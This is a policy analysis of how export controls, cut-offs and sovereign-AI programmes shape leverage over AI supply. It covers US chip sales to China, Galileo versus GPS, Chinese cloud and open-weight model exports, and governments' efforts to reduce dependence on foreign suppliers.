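The United States has tried both withholding chips from China and selling them. In 2019 it began cutting Huawei off from American technology, including semiconductors. In September 2023 Huawei announced a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese firm SMIC. *Ball game's over* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites the phone as evidence that Huawei had recovered. The recovery had taken about four years, with strong state support, and SMIC's manufacturing process was still several years behind that of TSMC in Taiwan.

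In 2022 the United States also restricted the chips that developers use to train AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and earned between $12 billion and $15 billion from it in China in 2024. The Commerce Department banned the H20 too in April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it very successfully, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Commerce lifted the ban three months later, in July, but the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it.

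In December 2025 Trump offered China a stronger chip, the H200. According to Brookings, the hope was to get Chinese companies "hooked" on good American chips, though not the best ones, so that they would neglect their own. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By mid-May 2026 they had not bought any H200s, because Beijing would not let them.

James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first H200 deliveries to China in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Brookings was therefore a little premature in concluding in June that American companies had no future in the Chinese market for AI chips.

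Beijing still limited how many chips entered the mainland. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American license, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by November. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

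Alibaba and ByteDance want American chips, so by Hirschman's reasoning they should argue for good relations with the United States. The main Chinese alternative comes from Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing and AI. Beijing overruled the two companies, so the dependence American officials hoped for had little chance to form.

Brookings thinks Beijing kept American AI chips out partly because it distrusted Washington. Chinese officials had watched Washington allow the H20, ban it and allow it again, and they expected the same to happen with the H200. This is plausible, but Brookings also describes a case in which Beijing kept American companies out without having been cut off first. In the early 2000s it refused to license Visa and Mastercard for payments inside China, to give its own UnionPay network time to grow. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard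 did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. So Beijing might have kept American AI chips out even if Washington had never banned one. The bans must have made that policy easier to defend to Chinese companies, but it is impossible to say how much difference they made.

Beijing's choice has held back Chinese AI, since by Brookings' account the shortage of computing power keeps Chinese models months behind American ones. Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by renting American chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Washington restricted this as well in its November 2026 export rule, which requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).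 Brookings, following the analyst Paul Triolo, considers the rented capacity too small to matter much. If the rule is well enforced, Chinese developers' results over the next year should show whether Brookings is right.

### GPS and Galileo

Europe began work on its substitute for GPS while the United States was still degrading the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 meters. In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo as a civilian system under European control.

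The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade it. Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo, which it had approved in 2002 even though the Pentagon had lobbied NATO allies against it. The first services began in December 2016, about 17 years after the proposal. By then the project had cost around €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates.

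Europe built Galileo partly because it feared being denied GPS, but also because the project brought contracts to European space companies. For well over a decade, Europe could not fully replace the GPS signal, so the United States could have exploited that dependence even though everyone knew a replacement was coming.

Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, gave Europe protection against a GPS cut-off, but GPS kept its users. The United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make the two systems' signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones in Europe relied on GPS and the other systems.

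With Galileo, Europe could then cut off others. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, it lost access to the encrypted Galileo signal for governments and armed forces, though British companies had helped build the system. The British government considered building its own system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. Britain could still use the American military signal, so losing Galileo was unpleasant but not dangerous.

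### How quickly a cut-off uses up leverage

The cases differ enormously in how long customers needed to find a substitute:

| What customers lost or feared losing | Time to a substitute | What the United States obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, June 2026 | Hours, with an older or rival model | Security commitments from Anthropic |
| Khan's Microsoft email, 2025 | Soon, for one account; at least eight months to plan new office software for the court | The warrants stayed in force through 2025 |
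| Chips for Huawei, from 2019 | About four years to an advanced phone processor | Delay to a Chinese competitor |
| GPS, never withdrawn from Europe | About 17 years | No concession sought |

Buyers can lose trust in a supplier long before they can do without it. The US Commerce Department reversed its H20 ban after three months, but by then Beijing had turned against the chip. More than a year later, China's own chips still could not fully replace American ones. Until buyers have a replacement, the supplier keeps a good deal of leverage. It may briefly have more than before, because customers no longer doubt that it is willing to carry out a threat. A government that depends on an American cloud could reasonably have taken a warning from Washington more seriously in July 2026 than in May.

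How long the remaining leverage lasts depends mainly on how long buyers need to replace what the supplier cut off. Buyers without China's resources may need longer to replace chips than the four years Huawei needed. China could also order its companies to use worse products for years, which an elected government would find difficult.

Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted to settle the Fable dispute quickly, Washington because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. A company in Berlin that uses a different American model can't be sure it won't lose access next. A long cut-off therefore harms Washington's interests even if it targets a single supplier or country, while a short one gives customers little reason to make political concessions.

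The cut-offs were better at slowing a rival than at changing a government's policy. Chip restrictions have kept Chinese developers behind, which was one of their purposes, and Washington did not need Beijing's agreement to achieve this. Its pressure on the court could work only if the court gave in, which it had not done after a year.

The Fable order is only six months old. Large organizations often sign multiyear contracts for cloud services and AI, so a customer that lost confidence in June 2026 may not be able to act until its contract comes up for renewal.

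## How much leverage Chinese AI exports give Beijing

Beijing is not known to have ordered a Chinese company to cut off a foreign AI customer, as Washington did with Fable. The argument for Chinese leverage therefore depends on what Chinese companies have sold and how hard it would be to replace. They have sold a great deal of telecommunications equipment and a fair amount of cloud services, but very few AI chips. Their most popular AI exports are free models, which they can't take back.

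### What China sells

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent run cloud services abroad, and Alibaba and Huawei are building more data centers in countries such as Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand. Low prices help them win customers. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), a February report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that list prices for Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia are commonly 20 to 40 percent below those for American services. State-linked credit, profits from other businesses and a price war at home contribute to the discount.

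The Chinese share of these markets is much less clear. Thibaut reports that Chinese firms hold the entire cloud market in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Mexico, Argentina and Peru. That cannot be right for Malaysia or Mexico, where Amazon and Microsoft both run data centers. The percentages seem to be based on the number of sites rather than computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data centers and found that Chinese-run projects outside China made up only 1 percent of the investment.

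Chinese companies also sell systems for running cities. Huawei claims to have supplied its "Safe City" products, which include cameras, face recognition and command centers, to more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. *The Digital Silk Road and Smart City Networks in the Indo-Pacific*, from the Indian think tank ORF, counts 26 countries in the region where Chinese companies have built or contracted smart-city systems. Some of these systems depend on AI, while others are little more than traffic cameras and a control room.

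Training and technical standards bring in less money, but the influence they give could last longer. China runs courses on AI and big data for Southeast Asian countries, and by the end of 2023 it had signed 108 standards agreements with 65 foreign and international bodies. According to Thibaut, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has led the drafting of more than 200 standards. A standard can favor the company that wrote it, because rivals have to redesign their products to comply. But an agreement to cooperate on standards doesn't oblige a country to adopt Chinese ones.

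### The Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road is the digital technology part of the Belt and Road Initiative. China's economic planning agency set out the idea in 2015. At first it consisted mostly of fiber-optic cables, telephone networks and city surveillance systems. From 2019 Chinese leaders mentioned it much less, because the United States was pressing other countries not to buy Chinese hardware and the label had become a liability. Provincial governments kept using the label and issued 42 documents on the subject in 2021.

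Xi Jinping revived the program in October 2023, when he told a Belt and Road forum that cooperation was moving from "hard connectivity to soft connectivity". By soft connectivity he meant services, online trade, scientific exchange and rules for AI. The change matters for leverage because Chinese companies could later withhold a service, but could not withhold a cable they had already finished.

Beijing probably did not plan the change for this reason. Thibaut gives commercial motives at least as much weight, since Chinese technology companies can make more than their home market will buy and Western governments have shut them out. The official formula is "government guidance and enterprise leadership", which leaves companies a lot of freedom. To win political support, Tencent and Alibaba labeled investments they had already planned in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects.

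The loose label also makes the program's size hard to establish. Only 17 countries had reportedly signed a Digital Silk Road memorandum by the start of 2024, but broader counts include about a third of the roughly 140 Belt and Road countries.

### Four stages from sale to dependence

*Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource* (NSDPI, 2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes how routine Chinese sales could turn into lasting leverage. In its account, Chinese vendors first supply hardware that a country urgently needs, then extend their control to software and AI platforms that the government uses every day. The government adapts its regulations in ways that favor the Chinese systems already in place, and the vendors use the project as a template for the next country. This sequence is a more detailed version of the "tech trap" that Cronin and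 Lai warn about.

Africa fits the start of the sequence well. Huawei had built about half of the continent's 3G networks and 70 percent of its 4G networks by 2021, and Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt have become major partners of the Digital Silk Road.

Evidence that exporting hardware gives Beijing control is harder to find. Tanzania is the closest example. Its Chinese-financed broadband network connected more of the country, but Thibaut reports that local firms got mostly low-value work and that the project left gaps in the country's ability to run the network itself. A government that can't operate its own network has good reason to stay on good terms with the people who can. Tanzania is clearly dependent, but Thibaut mentions no demand from Beijing and no Tanzanian decision that changed because of this dependence. Tanzania also canceled a $10 billion Chinese port.

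Saudi Arabia kept control of a cloud service that uses Chinese technology. Alibaba licensed the technology to a joint venture in Riyadh. Saudi Telecom Company owns 55 percent of the venture and leads its operations. If Alibaba withdrew, the venture would lose updates and expert help, but Saudi staff would still have the passwords. Saudi Arabia also buys from American suppliers, and it accepted American security conditions to get Nvidia chips.

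The Saudi case also suggests that Chinese vendors adapt to buyers' rules, not the other way around. Many developing countries now require data centers on their own territory and models adjusted to local needs, and Chinese companies have changed their products to comply. Alibaba accepted a minority stake for the same reason. Buyers may still adapt by writing Chinese technical specifications into later tenders, but the 108 standards agreements are not evidence that they have.

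Vendors have repeated their projects elsewhere, as Huawei's list of cities shows, but any company with a successful product does this. The list includes cities in Spain and Singapore, where few people would expect a camera system to determine foreign policy.

### Whether dependence changed any government's decision

Thibaut names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Serbia and Cuba as countries that consistently support China in international debates on AI, and attributes this partly to their dependence on Chinese infrastructure. But the report does not compare their positions before and after they bought that infrastructure. Cuba and Serbia were friendly to Beijing long before Chinese companies offered them cloud services. Poorer countries also have their own reasons to want AI training, technology transfer and a UN process in which they have a vote.

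In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. This was one of China's main diplomatic successes on AI, but it does not show whether AI exports give Beijing leverage, because countries that did not depend on China supported it too.

The Philippines is a better test of Beijing's leverage. Under President Rodrigo Duterte, it was Southeast Asia's fifth most active Digital Silk Road partner between 2018 and 2020, behind Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia. After Ferdinand Marcos Jr. became president in 2022, the government canceled several Chinese-funded infrastructure projects and hardened its attitude to Beijing. The projects were at an early stage, so the country lost little that it already used. Still, whatever dependence the earlier digital projects had created was not enough to keep the Philippines close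 to China.

Southeast Asia also offers a rough statistical test of whether buying Chinese AI leads to closer cooperation. Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos were the only countries there that received Chinese state-backed AI projects between 2006 and 2017. If early purchases led to closer cooperation, these three should have taken on more Digital Silk Road projects than their neighbors between 2018 and 2020. After controlling for income, phone and internet use, and economic freedom, there was no statistically significant difference. The estimates were 0.6 more projects a year or 1.4 fewer, depending on the model. Countries with freer economies did take on more projects, probably because they were easier places to do business.

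The test is weak. It covers only ten countries over three years and classes each as an importer or a non-importer, so it can't show whether large importers behave differently from small ones. Its definition of an AI project is so broad that Cambodia's included 200 donated ultrasound machines. It also measures whether countries do more business with China, not whether they obey Beijing. Still, the result is evidence against the view that an early AI purchase naturally leads to many more.

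### Too few chips to export

China doesn't have enough AI chips for itself. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, could power about 113,000 Huawei chips. The estimate is based on how much power the computers could use, which was inferred from the number of cooling units visible in satellite images. Together, the chips would match the performance of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

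The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

National sales figures are just as striking. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they come to

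*907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000*

The United States allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which together would provide at least as much computing power as 87,500 H100s. That is slightly more than the total capacity at Horinger, a data-center hub in Inner Mongolia. Chinese suppliers could not have matched the offer without diverting a large site's worth of chips from customers at home.

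Those customers already want more than Huawei can make. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that no 910C chips were left to buy. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer 950DT chips at a single site, and Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The same article describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology and considering markets including Malaysia and Egypt.

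Within days, however, a headline reported that Huawei had put its plans for foreign chip sales on hold (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). In October, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 quoted Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying that the company's chip supply fell far short of domestic demand and that it had no plans for now to expand fully overseas (*华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026).

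The shortage is likely to last for years. Export controls deny Huawei the best manufacturing machines and the latest fast memory from South Korea and the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

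Beijing gains little leverage from offering AI chips, because it has few to export, and little from threatening to cut off supply, because few foreign customers have installed any. Huawei also lacks the loyalty that Nvidia has among programmers. Its AI chips had just 5,270 monthly active developers in September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek has published tools that let the same code run on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for customers to switch to Huawei but also to leave it.

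Beijing could still send chips to a few small countries as political gifts despite the shortage at home, which is a much bigger obstacle to winning a large share of the world market. A shipment of 5,000 chips would be about half a percent of the 910Cs sold by March, and it could run useful models for a government the size of Laos's. Chinese companies are good at making models run on modest hardware, and Huawei sells ready-made "AI-in-a-box" systems that work on networks it has already built.

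China also rents a lot of computing power from other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an October forecast that China would have remote access to foreign computing power equal to about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, which weakens Brookings' claim that rented capacity is too small to matter. The forecast predates Washington's November rule on renting to Chinese companies, so the 2027 figure may now be too high. As long as Chinese developers need foreign data centers, countries such as Malaysia have something Beijing wants.

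American chips could in theory make up for the shortage that limits China's AI exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, and let it build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. China received nowhere near that many. If it had, the data centers' foreign customers would have depended on both governments, because Beijing could have ordered the operator to stop and Washington could have blocked further chip deliveries.

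### Models that anyone can keep

Open-weight models are China's most successful AI export. Akimitsu's figure of about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 covers mainly software developers who pay by use. It leaves out copies that companies and ministries run on their own machines, for which there is no reliable count. The models are cheap and support many languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 reportedly works in 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4, an American open-weight rival, works in 12.

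A buyer that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Beijing could apply pressure only through future versions, hosting or technical support, and each gives it little leverage.

Beijing would find it hard to withhold the next version of a model from just one country. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it, so the only sure way to keep it from Indonesia, for example, is to withhold it from every country. That would hurt China's friends and lose the popularity that made the threat possible. The developer could instead sell access to its models country by country rather than publish them. Beijing would then have the kind of leverage the United States has, but only over customers who stayed, and many would prefer to keep using the last free version or switch to another company's model.

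Beijing has more control when customers rent a Chinese model from a Chinese cloud. Alibaba sells its models to foreign companies this way through its Bailian service. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to drop a customer, that customer might lose access within minutes. The customer could then find another host for the same open-weight model, or run the model itself if it had the chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that popular models have begun running on Chinese-made chips. Some hosting may therefore come to depend on China for hardware too, though the chip shortage limits that for now.

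Technical support matters most to governments with few engineers. A ministry that relies on Huawei's staff to maintain a model and connect it to government records could be in serious trouble if they left, even if the ministry owned the model. It could train or hire other people, which takes time but doesn't require a rival chip industry.

A Chinese model can also influence its users, for example by repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan. This may matter a good deal for public opinion, but it is not leverage because it involves no threat, and the owner of an open-weight model can retrain it.

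### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through open-source releases or scientific papers is exempt. Future open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

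China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the rules was to prevent misuse. The rules would still give Beijing a clearer legal way to refuse a particular buyer. A government that wanted to install a restricted Chinese model in its own data center might need Beijing's approval, much as a Gulf state needs Washington's to buy Nvidia chips.

The exemption protects existing users because it covers models they have already downloaded, so the draft would affect Beijing's leverage mainly in future deals. The draft does not cover Chinese remote services, unlike the American order against Fable, which stopped people from using a model remotely. However, Beijing might not need an export rule to stop those services. It has already kept Alibaba and ByteDance from buying American chips they wanted, so it can probably make a Chinese cloud company drop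 a foreign customer.

A licensing system could also make Chinese models less appealing. Many buyers choose them to protect themselves against American restrictions, and they may worry if Beijing claims a similar power. The rules are still a draft, and the simpler process for open-source releases suggests that Beijing does not want to drive those users away.

### How AI exports compare with Chinese loans

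China's policy banks also finance digital projects, so a country can depend on China for both financing and technology. In 2007, for example, China Eximbank lent Laos 280 million yuan for an electronic government system. A country with such a loan could face pressure from the bank over repayment and from the vendor over maintenance. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of joint threat, but there is no sign that Beijing has made one.

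China's spending on digital projects abroad is small next to the rest of its overseas lending. Thibaut cites AidData's estimate that China had committed or financed more than $74 billion of Digital Silk Road projects by 2021, about 5 percent of the $1.5 trillion it provided for overseas development over two decades. A separate count includes 155 state-backed AI projects in developing countries between 2000 and 2017, worth $4.5 billion in total, or an average of $29 million each. That count ends before the current generation of AI, and the total must be much larger now. But a $29 million project is unlikely to leave a government so indebted that it has to give up a port.

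Beijing has less direct control over technology exporters than over its policy banks. Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that compete with each other abroad. Coercing foreign customers would also hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba, like other Chinese online shopping companies, earns most of its money at home, so losing a foreign cloud customer would hardly hurt it. Huawei depends heavily on foreign sales and earned about $5.8 billion in Africa in 2019. If Beijing used Huawei's networks to coerce one African government, the company could lose contracts with many others.

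The reported political returns from AI exports are also smaller than those from Chinese finance. Small countries switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing around the time they received Chinese money, and China Development Bank made Argentina keep two dam projects. The best-documented returns from AI exports are friendly statements in UN debates and quick support for a new Chinese-led organization, both of which are easy for governments to give. Thibaut reports a 2025 finding that Chinese development projects raised public approval of China's government by an average of more than 2.2 percentage points a year in the places studied. That finding covers development finance as a whole and describes goodwill rather than leverage.

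## How governments try to reduce their dependence, and how far they succeed

Governments that buy AI from abroad can limit what a supplier country could demand of them, and many are trying to. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects across 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023. Ten countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, started their first projects in 2026, but 40 percent of the countries still have only one.

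Officials call the goal AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a workshop held in June 2026, describes the term as "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". Here it means a government's ability to decide how people use AI on its territory and to keep it running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Many projects give governments control over how AI is used but don't ensure that it would keep running. A health ministry that writes every rule for a cloud service could still lose it overnight if an American company runs the servers.

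### What each kind of policy protects

Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies. The table gives an example of each main type of strategy. Many of the details come from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index last updated in August. The last column is inferred from who supplies and runs each program, not from an actual cut-off.

| Policy | Program | Cost | Foreign suppliers | What would probably still run after a US cut-off |
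|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud | $3.54 billion | Oracle, Nvidia | The machines, once somebody replaced Oracle as operator |
| Domestic operation under local law | S3NS and Bleu, France | No public figure found | Google, Microsoft | The service, but without updates |
| National chips | Rapidus, Japan | Another $4 billion in 2026 | Makers of chip machinery | Existing production, until machines needed foreign parts |
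| National computing capacity | Britain's public supercomputers | £2 billion | Nvidia | Installed machines |
| National model | A.X K1, South Korea | Undisclosed | Nvidia | The model, on chips already in the country |
| Open-weight model at home | Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen | Typically under $10 million a model | Alibaba | The stored copy |
| Tested backup | No national program found | – | – | Whatever had passed the test |
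| Several suppliers | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.1 billion | Mostly American chipmakers | Installed machines |
| Pooled regional capacity | 1HealthAI, Spain and the EU | $97.1 million | Not yet announced | Installed machines, once it opens |

Local hosting keeps data in the country and gives the government physical access to the machines. Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's government cloud on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. If Washington ordered Oracle to stop, G42's affiliate Core42 might be able to take over because it already provides the underlying infrastructure, but G42 may soon have American owners too.

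France has gone further by taking the American company out of daily operations. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University study (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), describes two examples. S3NS, in which the French defense company Thales has a majority stake, runs a cloud on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. An American agency would struggle to give orders to their French staff, but Google or Microsoft could still stop sending new software and security fixes. The clouds would work normally at first, but they would become riskier to use as unrepaired flaws accumulated.

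Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers less legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, although it is separate from the company's worldwide network and only EU residents operate it. Clouds with no connection to the supplier's network are best able to survive a cut-off. Governments use them mainly for defense and intelligence, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are.

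Public computing capacity protects ordinary services better than it protects access to the best models. Britain plans to expand its capacity twentyfold by 2030, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If foreign suppliers cut Britain off, it could still run capable models for some hospitals and tax offices, but it could not train a rival to the strongest American ones.

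Making chips at home would remove a deeper dependence, though slowly. Japan approved its latest funding for the chipmaker Rapidus in April 2026, according to Reuters coverage that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Even if Rapidus succeeded, it would still need machines from the Dutch company ASML.

South Korea wants models that no foreign company can withdraw. A group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips and published it for anyone to use. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the Chinese model Kimi K3.

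A weaker model can be good enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that Ticino's version does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. The canton doesn't need a frontier model for this work, so losing access to one would affect the work little.

Most countries start from a foreign open-weight model because adapting one is cheap. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE all have projects that use Alibaba's Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies, since a website that distributes models can close as easily as a paid service. Access to Chinese models may depend on the US government as well as the Chinese government. In July 2026, American technology companies lobbied against reported plans in Washington to restrict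 Chinese open-weight models. A stored copy is useless without enough hardware to run it, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI processors for that model.

### Backups, several suppliers and shared capacity

Woodward and Rogoyski want organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model at home. For security-critical work, they recommend regularly practicing the switch to that model. They name no government that does this across its services. Their closest example is the United States, where the president directed national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems. The US government is evidently wary of depending on a single American company.

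India's program reduces its dependence on any single company more than its dependence on the United States. Chavez describes how the IndiaAI Mission subsidizes computing from several providers and decides who gets it. This protects users if one provider fails or raises its prices, but American chips remain central to India's AI. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* reports that Indian government platforms also still run on Amazon's cloud. An American order to Amazon could therefore disrupt government services even if the subsidized computers kept working.

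Keeping all data in one country also leaves it vulnerable to physical attack. Iranian strikes in 2026 took down two of Amazon's three data centers in the UAE, causing severe outages in banking and payments. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) explains that the UAE's rules on keeping data at home had limited customers' use of backups abroad. An encrypted copy in a friendly country could protect against both military strikes and American orders if a company outside American jurisdiction held it.

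Shared facilities give countries and institutions access to equipment they could not afford alone. In Galicia, Spanish and EU bodies are jointly paying for 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputer and support service for health research. The University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a much smaller facility, which it hopes will serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. But countries and institutions that share a facility come to depend on each other, as Britain found when it lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal.

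### The EU's cloud and AI bill

The European Union is trying to use its governments' purchasing power to reduce dependence on American clouds, but its main bill is not yet law. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, together with a revision of the EU's law on chips. (The better-known AI Act regulates what companies may do with AI. The new bill concerns who supplies it.)

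According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the bill aims to triple the EU's data-center capacity in five to seven years, partly through faster permits. Member states would have to assess the risks foreign suppliers pose to their sovereignty. The legislative tracker BILL (2026) describes four assurance levels for cloud services. Providers would prove that they meet a level through self-assessment or an independent audit, and public buyers would have to use services that met a minimum level.

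Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the bill becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on November 18, still listed the bill as legislation in progress. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for less reliance on foreign providers a week before that update.

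The bill's critics expect opposite results. CCIA, a technology industry association, fears in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that foreign companies will lose business. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, finds the bill "more likely to preserve the status quo", which would mean American companies have less to fear than CCIA suggests. One reason is that the bill treats dependence largely as an information-security problem, but a cloud that is very secure against hackers can still shut down if the US government orders its owner to stop the service. Another is that the strictest rules depend on a link to "public order", which limits the public services they can cover.

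### What suppliers offer

American suppliers profit from governments' demand for independence. Nvidia sells complete "AI factories", which combine chips, networking and software, often for a national telephone company to run. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries by June 2026 and cite a report that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. A telephone company that owns such a system could keep using it if further supplies were cut off, but Nvidia's programming tools make it costly to switch to another supplier's chips.

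OpenAI offers local access to its closed models. It had 18 country partnerships by June, about half of them involving Stargate, its data-center program. Partners can adapt the models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect them or keep a copy. Suppliers can also leave for commercial reasons. OpenAI had shelved its British Stargate project by the time Meinhardt and colleagues wrote.

Cloud companies have concentrated on keeping data private. Confidential computing encrypts data even while a processor is working on it, so the cloud provider cannot read it. Microsoft also lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. These measures protect well against foreign surveillance, but they don't prevent a cut-off, because a provider can turn off the service without reading the customer's data.

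Open-weight models come closest to giving buyers something they can keep permanently. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Meta's Llama is a basis for 14 of the 25 national model projects whose origins CNAS could identify.

Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that American law still applies to the companies. A lawsuit might give customers some time if the company asked a court to block the order instead of obeying it right away, but Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours.

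### Whether any guarantee binds Washington

Chavez argues in Lawfare that the United States is selling AI sovereignty to countries that want it partly to protect themselves from the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has promised countries "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Chavez calls this sovereignty at the deployment layer, meaning that the buyer decides how to set up a system and what rules apply to its use, while the United States still controls much of the supply of chips, advanced models and cloud services.

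That may be enough for a country that mainly wants AI in its own language or needs help paying for a data center, but it does little for one that fears another June 2026. Chavez wants the American AI Exports Program to offer clear terms for suspending service and practical rights to leave and take systems elsewhere. He acknowledges that these would narrow the gap but not end American leverage.

CNAS proposed that the program make four commitments:

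- **Security:** help buyers pay for confidential computing.
- **Resilience:** encourage backups across borders for less sensitive work.
- **Openness:** offer open-weight models that buyers can run themselves.
- **Partnership:** favor American groups that work with local companies.

CNAS cites Honduras as an example of partnership. The California company MeetKai set up a national AI platform there through the state telephone company. Local staff might keep such a system running longer after a cut-off, but only open models give a buyer something that Washington cannot later withdraw. CNAS would still keep the most advanced American models closed and offer them to trusted markets, so a buyer that needed the best model could still be cut off.

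None of the offers that Chavez, CNAS or Meinhardt and colleagues describe binds the American government. A company can promise to pay compensation or to sue, but it can't promise that Washington won't change the law. The UAE's license-free status comes from a Commerce Department rule, which the department could rewrite. Woodward and Rogoyski want formal agreements with published criteria, remedies, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Washington could break even a signed agreement, though that would have worse consequences for it than withdrawing an informal assurance.

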